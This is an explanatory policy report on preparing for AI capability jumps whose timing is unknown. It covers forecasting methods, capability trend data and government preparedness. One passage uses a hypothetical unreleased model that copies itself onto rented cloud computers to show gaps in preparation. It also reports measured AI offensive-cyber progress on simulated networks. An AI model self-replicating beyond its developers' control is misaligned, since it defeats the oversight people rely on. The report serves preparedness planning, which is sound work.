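# Preparing for sudden AI capability jumps whose timing is unknown: standing capacity versus dated forecasts

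## What does it mean to prepare for an AI advance whose date is unknown?

Artificial intelligence systems sometimes gain an ability with serious consequences for public safety, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than governments and companies can adjust. Such a gain is called a capability jump, even if progress inside the laboratories was smooth. Nobody can reliably predict when the next jump will come, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how to prepare. One approach is to keep people, legal powers and plans ready at all times. Another is to plan backwards from a forecast date.

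A hypothetical government agency must learn to test dangerous AI models and contain one that gets out of control. It has no team for this, and hiring and vetting specialists, setting up secure computers and agreeing terms with developers will take three years. The agency may need the team next month or in ten years. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does this kind of testing, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes systems that rival or beat human experts in a growing number of fields.

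The three years are the agency's lead time, which is how long a preparation takes from the decision to start until it works. Onset is when the new capability first exists, or when its first use calls for a response. Warning time is how long before onset a signal clear enough to act on appears. If the agency waits for such a signal and gets it six months ahead, its team will be ready two and a half years after onset. If it starts now and onset is ten years off, the team will be ready seven years early, and somebody will have to pay its members, stop them leaving and keep their skills up to date. During those seven years the agency would have standing capacity, meaning people, information, legal powers, stocks and rehearsed procedures kept ready whatever the expected date of onset.

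A dated forecast predicts that a capability will arrive by or around a given date, either as a single estimate or as a spread of probabilities. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, discusses one such spread from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80 per cent of the probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker's summary: "it could be next year, or it could be 6 presidential terms from now". The most likely US presidential term is the next one, at 35 per cent, so an agency that prepared only for that term would have chosen the wrong one about two times in three. The forecast also concerns a very general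 milestone, and a narrower danger could arrive well before it.

Forecasts can also change during a long preparation. Three months after publishing its forecasting model, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reported that he had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to an earlier date. An agency with no date in mind can still use a hazard rate, the chance that onset comes in a given year if it has not come already. At an illustrative steady rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance of onset during the three years of building is about 27 per cent, even if the agency starts today.

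### Who sees a new capability first

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the largest developers, defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold measures computing, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. The legislature recognized this limitation, noting that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and ordered a yearly review of the definition from 2027.

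Developers and outside testers run capability tests, in which they give a model tasks and score the results, but judging danger requires more than a score. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that testers should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. In one biology study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work itself. Scores also vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the skill of the user, so a weak result may reflect a weak test.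 An agency could therefore struggle to name the month an advance occurred, even in hindsight.

Developers usually know of a capability before anyone else because they build, test and use a model in-house before selling it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this private period at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, in-house from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors.

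Outside testers get less time with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists testing periods including three weeks for the evaluator METR with GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio with GPT-5.5 in 2026. An agency that learns of a model from its launch announcement gets no warning. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement could fall entirely between two summaries.

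In the newest case, from December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

### Two planning styles

Much government planning follows what specialists call "predict, then act". Officials rank threats by likelihood and impact, pick the most important and prepare for them on a schedule. Lempert and Miro's training course for climate planners, *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, treats this as a form of optimisation, which gets the most benefit for the least cost and works well when uncertainties are small.

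Marchau et al., in the opening chapter of a 2019 textbook, grade uncertainty using everyday examples. Past experience is enough to predict the rubbish collection. A shopper choosing between supermarket queues can put rough odds on each. Someone who keeps an umbrella in the car can list a few possible futures but cannot put odds on them. The next level is deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how probable its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. The date of an AI capability jump arguably qualifies simply because experts do not know or cannot agree on how probable the possible dates are.

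Britain's pandemic planning shows how preparing for a specific forecast can fail. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not foresee spread by people without symptoms, which defined COVID-19. The register was right to expect a pandemic, but the preparations depended on details that turned out to be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues add that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. An agency that needs three years to prepare would therefore have at least a year too little if it waited for an emerging threat to enter the assessment.

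Marchau et al. describe an alternative called "monitor and adapt," in which planners build abilities that would help in many futures, watch how events unfold and adjust. Planners using this approach focus on response functions, which are things a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as verifying a report or halting a deployment. Mengesha and colleagues show how to derive these functions without a forecast. Planners can ask, for example, who would detect an unreleased model that copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, which agency would be responsible, and which legal powers would let officials shut the machines down. Any question they can't answer is a gap in preparation, regardless of when such an event might happen.

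Some of these gaps are cheap to close. A low-regret measure is a preparation that costs little or pays for itself even if the feared event never comes. One example from Mengesha and colleagues is naming in advance the lead institution for each type of AI crisis, which they rate as relatively budget-neutral. The three-year team, by contrast, costs real money every year, and their method, as they acknowledge, identifies what a government should hold but not when to invest in it. The method also still relies partly on prediction, because somebody has to choose the scenarios, and a library heavy with one type of crisis will favour the response functions that suit it. Marchau et al. add that the approach has drawbacks, and that it offers little advantage over prediction where the uncertainties are well understood or the decision-maker has few options.

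Most real plans combine estimates of particular risks with a standing capacity to respond. The UK government's Resilience Action Plan still ranks risks by likelihood and impact, but it also assesses the state's general ability to respond. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a US emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities and stand ready to alert national security advisers when one appears.

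Another mixed approach relies on triggers. A trigger is an observable event or measurement that starts an action agreed in advance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a scheme in which developers announce how they will test their models, which results would set off a heightened response and what security measures would follow, then run the tests at set intervals. Developers using this scheme still have to guess which capabilities are worth testing for, but not when they will arrive. A staged response plan increases the measures in steps, each with its own trigger, responsible body and end condition. So far such commitments mostly bind the developers. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that company policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the shared protocols and standing venues that people would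 need if prevention failed.

### Three kinds of clock

Preparations also differ in what sets their timing, and some are timed to a calendar date. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an August open letter that organisations have only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. A reader who believes the letter can count forward from August and see which defences would be finished in time. If the agency timed its preparations this way, it would pick a year and start three years earlier.

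Other preparations have deadlines triggered by an event. California's law sets two. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These countdowns start late, because three of the four kinds of incident the law lists involve harm that has already happened.

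*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The first model to reach a given level of ability is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. Toner estimates that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Defenders can use the buffer to repair systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stock protective equipment, but if these preparations take three years and the buffer lasts two, they will finish a year late. Toner warns that the buffer may be far shorter than expected, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better hackers. The buffer also protects only against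 people who get the capability later, and gives no time to prepare if the danger lies in the first model itself or in the company that holds it.

The remaining preparations don't depend on a date. Wasil and colleagues draw theirs from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. They propose a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with employees at AI companies, government inspectors resident in the companies' offices, and emergency drills. The drills may follow a regular schedule, but that schedule doesn't depend on a forecast. The think tank Chatham House recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements, treaties that governments can keep ready until a crisis gives them a reason to sign.

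New discoveries can change the deadline for a preparation that is already planned. Standards for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers were available before the discoveries of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish adopting them several years from now. The discoveries led both companies to set a new date, the first half of 2027.

### The main positions

There are four camps on these choices. The first wants capacity whatever the date. Wasil and colleagues and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* both argue that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it happens. The second plans around a near date, starting from scenarios such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, in which several milestones on the way to superintelligence fall within months of each other in 2027. The same group's later road map, which Astral Codex Ten discusses in *Introducing Plan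 A*, sets out what to do from a similar starting point. The third camp, chiefly Ord, divides effort between early and late arrival, favouring early dates somewhat more than the raw probabilities warrant while still supporting work that takes five or more years to produce results. The fourth doubts that sudden jumps deserve special preparation and expects ordinary institutions to absorb AI as it comes. Britain's risk register gives this view some official support by classing AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one.

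The date is only part of the disagreement. A person who expects onset in 2028 and a person who expects it in 2045 could both vote to fund the agency's team this year, if they agreed that the team takes three years to build and that no clear signal will come three years ahead. They would be more likely to disagree about the cost of keeping it. Ord, who puts his own median for transformative AI at 2038, thinks people can still plan with a very wide spread of probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues leave their scenarios unweighted because they do not trust the weights. Neither regards ignorance of the date as a reason to wait, and the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual in a list of mistakes.

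## Do AI capabilities really arrive in jumps?

Standing capacity is easiest to justify if dangerous abilities appear with little notice. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether this happens, partly because they use the word "jump" for at least four different events.

In a trend break, a measured ability grows faster than its past trend. In a threshold crossing, the ability grows at its usual pace but passes a level that matters, such as the point at which a model's attacks on a company network usually work. A sudden release gives many more people access to an existing ability. In a sudden recognition, people notice, or finally believe, what models could already do, even though the technology may not have changed.

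When a company keeps a model private for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, outsiders see half a year of progress in one day, even if the company saw steady improvement. The size of that step depends on the pace of progress. An ability that doubles every eight months grows by a factof about 1.7 in six months, while one that doubles every two months grows eightfold. So the faster steady progress is, the more it looks like a jump to anyone who sees it only at launches.

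### How steady progress has sudden effects

Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish the whole task about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it finishes 35 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent it finishes 82 per cent of the time. An 18-point rise in per-step reliability therefore turns a tool that nearly always fails at the whole task into one that usually completes it. For longer tasks, the change comes later and is steeper. With fifty steps, 90 per cent reliability per step gives a success rate of about half a per cent, and 98 per cent gives 36 per cent.

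The example assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot repair them. Real AI agents check their work, so they succeed more often than in the example at a given per-step reliability, but their success rate still rises steeply over part of the reliability range.

The threshold also depends on who is using the model. A firm that wants its accounts done needs the right answer first time, while an attacker who can retry for free needs only one success. At 11 per cent per attempt, ten attempts give a 68 per cent chance of at least one success, and at 35 per cent they give 99 per cent. A model can therefore be dangerous while still too unreliable for any business to buy. AISI has found intermediate success rates on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports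 that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished one range in six out of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three out of ten. The ranges have no active defenders, though, and on a real network a failed attempt may alert somebody.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains come from the models or from the way people score them. That year, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities" on some tasks, including multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines these as abilities where performance stays random up to some scale, then rises well above random.

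Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of this might be a mirage. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer. A model adding two long numbers gets nothing for having four digits out of five correct, so its score can stay near zero while its accuracy on each digit steadily improves, as with the steps in the ten-step task. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to each piece of the correct answer, the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

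Later work found that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tracked models during training on two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. It scored answers by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the right choice, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities. All three improved abruptly once the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that a small, well-trained model can have an ability that a larger, poorly trained one lacks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who were more skeptical and attributed the supposed new abilities to memory, linguistic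 knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

The choice of metric can make a capability appear to jump, but it does not explain every jump. The remaining question is partly one of definition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt under a pass-or-fail score but continuous under a finer one.

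For the response, the threshold matters even if a finer metric was rising smoothly all along, because a hospital whose records have been stolen has the same damage to deal with. But the dispute affects how much warning testers get. If a smooth quantity underlies the sudden one, testers who measure it can see the threshold coming, for example by watching per-step reliability climb from 80 to 90 per cent. If Du and colleagues are right about some abilities, the finer score bends at the same moment as the coarse one, and testers would have to know the critical loss in advance to get any warning.

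### What the trend lines show

METR publishes the most widely used measure of progress in AI agents, the time horizon, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs a model six times on each, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

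METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that AI time horizons doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023, compared with METR's previous estimate of 165 days since 2023. The new estimate used a larger set of tasks, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in measurement. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

Measured cyber capabilities have grown faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. This is the clearest measured trend break of 2026, and AISI says it cannot tell whether the two models are an isolated step or the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive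 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an independent study by Lyptus Research that also found an acceleration, from a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 to one every 5.7 months since 2024.

The gap between AISI's two estimates matters a great deal to an agency that needs three years to build a testing team. Over three years, the length of the tasks that models can do would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every eight months, and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI's estimate moved from one figure to the other in three months, and AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

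The tests are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. AISI's longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so under a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). AISI imposes the cap so that it can compare models over time, but results under it understate what models can do. When a model solves all the longest tasks, the results can show that it beat the trend but not by how much. METR warns that its own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and as of October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it had no time horizons for several newer frontier models. A second break in the trend later in 2026 could have gone unmeasured.

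AISI has measured a shrinking lag between closed frontier models and the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on the cyber ranges. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten AISI measured earlier. For a bank worried about ordinary criminals, the date an open model gains a capability may matter more than the date a closed model first had it.

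### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics, which has a long record from before AI, went through this whole change in one year. Famous conjectures used to be resolved slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures listed on Wikipedia and estimated that half of them would be resolved within about 100 years. At that rate, about 0.7 problems on a list of 100 would be resolved each year. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

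The count looks like a trend break, but it is the kind of pass-or-fail metric that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, because a problem is either solved or not. Models' mathematical skill had been improving for years beforehand. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems designed for top human experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. If many open problems are similarly difficult, steadily improving models would start solving them at about the same time. Nobody has a continuous measure of skill at research mathematics that would show whether the improvement itself sped up. Another explanation, that AI had merely become good at finding counterexamples, fits the data badly. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found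 that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Part of the shock came from OpenAI publishing 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day, 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made headway on roughly 9 per cent. It solved 63 per cent of the 372 in full and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Earlier efforts had used swarms of 10,000 agents. When an attempt costs so little, a company can try every well-known problem it can find and release the successes together.

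Outsiders had some notice. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two old conjectures resolved in late July, one 153 years old, and ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August from an internal version of its next model. Mathematicians were still stunned in October. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, had expected a few of the problems he cared about to be solved eventually, but not all at once, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, "was complete science fiction". Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis on 20 November, working with internal Claude models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove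 the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a week before the proof, forecasters had still expected one around 2035.

The ability then spread within weeks. On 26 November an engineering student in France opened a website where anyone with an AI subscription could set an agent to work on open problems, and by the following Monday it listed 2,616 as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that many of these problems came from a catalogue of number sequences and that some agents had proved wrongly stated versions of their problems.

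Very little of this called for an emergency response. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected some once people had absorbed the ideas. The weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December are different because they concern systems already in use. An agency watching mathematics in October would have learned how fast a field can change, but not which field would change next.

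### Will AI research by AI make jumps larger?

If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could speed up and depart from its earlier smooth trend. Yudkowsky draws this lesson from the Riemann proof, arguing that the methods behind it should make AI good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that AI is already integral to research at leading companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming.

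The most detailed public figures come from Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in October. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that an internal index built on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, against 0.091 before. That is about 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data fit either a modest acceleration or none. The new model, Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more investment and computing power, which can raise a model's score without self-improvement.

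An average over 92 tests can also hide a jump in the few abilities that matter for safety. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google reporting "a significant step up in capability" in its safety domains compared with earlier Gemini models. Google could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's warning levels for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

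The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account at the end of November. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models, according to Mathur (2026), *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Things may have changed since the report, whose automation figures run only to September, and Google has released several models in recent months. But Mathur reports no measurements, and the head of a company competing for customers has reasons to describe its progress this way. The October figures are the better evidence until Google publishes a newer index.

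However, they are weak evidence about what comes later. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but staff handed 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April. Humans still had to work on the other 88 per cent. If that is crudely taken as 88 per cent of all the work, research would go only about 14 per cent faster even if AI did the rest instantly, which is too little for the index to detect with confidence. Research could go at most twice as fast if the human share fell to 50 per cent, ten times as fast at 10 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 1 per cent. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, as with the ten-step task, and the index could look steady for years beforehand.

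Whether the human share can fall that far depends on which tasks are left. According to iXBT, people at DeepMind are still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run went wrong. A computer can't check this work the way it checks a proof, so Yudkowsky's argument applies least to these tasks. Experiments also take hours or weeks to run on chips, and better code shortens only some of that time.

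## How far can dated forecasts of AI progress be trusted?

Forecasters put dates on advanced AI mainly by surveying researchers, pooling the estimates of a crowd, modeling the computing power that AI needs, or extending a measured trend such as METR's time horizon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of all four methods, found that estimates from each had moved earlier over the previous five years. But nobody can yet check any of the methods against the outcome, because the AI they forecast does not exist yet.

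Dated forecasts are usually for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. That is much broader than a single dangerous ability such as hacking, and they note that dangerous abilities may come first. Their review dates from early 2026, so it doesn't cover most of this year's advances. Language models wrote most of it, though the human team checked every reference.

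### How forecasters arrive at a date

Katja Grace and colleagues run the best-known surveys, which cover thousands of researchers who present at the main AI conferences. In 2022 the median respondent saw an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023 the median date was 2047, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. The date had barely changed before 2023. It was 2061 in a survey published in 2018.

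Survey forecasts depend heavily on the question asked. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, because employers have to adopt a technology before it replaces anyone. But even with the same definition, a change of wording moves the estimate by ten to fifteen years. The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked similar questions, so the 13-year shift between them probably reflects a real change of opinion. The 2047 date is less reliable, since different wording could have put it a decade earlier or later.

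Respondents also know more about AI than about forecasting, and people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. Past forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were asked. The 2047 estimate, made 24 years ahead, fits that pattern.

Crowd platforms such as Metaculus combine the forecasts of many participants and score each one, and prediction markets do something similar by having people bet money. Both react to news faster than a yearly survey. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, a platform must define the event precisely enough for someone to judge whether it has happened, and the narrower event is usually easier to achieve, which makes the forecast date earlier. Prediction markets handle distant events badly because a bettor's stake stays locked up until the question is settled,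 so few people trade and someone with a financial interest in AI can move the price.

Other models start from a physical quantity, such as the amount of computation needed to train a human-level system. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 estimates this amount using the brain, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution as reference points. It then projects how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, and forecasts the range of years in which they will be able to afford enough.

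The weak point in Cotra's forecast is its figure for the brain's computing capacity, because estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude. How many years such an error adds or removes depends on how fast computing grows. Developers have been increasing the computation used to train their largest models at least fourfold each year, and at that rate a tenfold error moves the date by less than two years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, a tenfold error would move the date by more than six years, and a 10,000-fold error would move it by 27 years. Cotra's median moved from about 2050 to about 2040 between 2020 and 2022, and analyses with newer trend data give about 2030. Critics have examined the model's assumptions, but nobody has systematically replicated it.

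Extrapolating a trend stays closer to the data, but it assumes that the trend will continue, and the forecaster has to decide which point on it marks the milestone. The AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizon to date an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In an August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which task length corresponds to the milestone, or whether any does. People also disagree about whether the trend will bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different dates.

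The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. The gain is 0.5 if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the forecaster estimates how long the gain will take to double. But the gain is hard to measure. In a 2025 trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced developers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is still a reason to distrust engineers' reports of their own speed.

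A much simpler method uses only the number of past failures. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success on the next attempt as 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. If each year since the field's founding workshop in 1956 counts as one failed attempt, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72, or about 1.4 per cent. This hazard rate is higher if an attempt is defined as a fixed increase in research effort or computing, because many more of those now happen each year. Tom Davidson's version of the method gives dates from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending on how an attempt is defined. The method is useful mainly as a check on models whose errors may all be in the same direction.

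### What happened when people could check

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 older predictions about AI and found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Many of the 95 were informal remarks about loosely defined targets, so the result is weak evidence about modern methods. It suggests, though, that expertise in AI is not enough to make a forecast date reliable.

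Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge. From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how well models would do on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) guessed too low, and the true scores fell at the far upper end of the ranges they had thought possible. The superforecasters missed by the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

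The researchers could improve because they saw the results. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. If it happens, the odds that the first has the better model triple, and if it does not, they halve, so one result is weak evidence. But if they give those same chances to each of 20 separate events and 12 happen, the evidence favours the first by about 2,000 to one. A one-time event such as the arrival of AGI will supply only one result, too late for planners to use.

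Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. A tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that scoring can identify people who consistently beat the average. It is unknown whether their skill carries over to distant and unprecedented events. In another tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

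In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at only 30 per cent. About a year later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, with Claude. A strict judge might question whether this counts as AI solving the problem, given Alpöge's part in it. If it does count, the first group's forecast was far better, but one result cannot show whether they understood AI better or were simply more optimistic.

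A vague forecast can sometimes be made testable. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, then defines "powerful AI" precisely enough that the forecast could be proved wrong and describes the progress that would have to come first. It argues that the forecast will probably fail. The forecast window closes in a few months.

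### How the AI 2027 date moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so anyone can track how its dated forecasts change. Eli Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing it. By the time the scenario appeared in April 2025, the group considered 2027 an illustrative early date, though many news outlets reported it as a prediction. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

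In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent as more data came in. At 65 per cent, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Before allowing for any help from AI itself, they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further.

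The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August revision moved the forecasts slightly earlier still. By then Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

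In November the group returned to a forecast of 2027, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

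Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, though Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

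The evidence for this revision is uneven. The rise in benchmark scores was measured, though imprecisely, while the share due to AI is a judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Employees using the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The assessment also covers only one company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration of its own in October.

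Other forecasters had also expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lower expectations were understandable outside Anthropic, because people could argue from the public models alone that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This is a serious problem for extrapolating trends, because the most recent data points may be secret.

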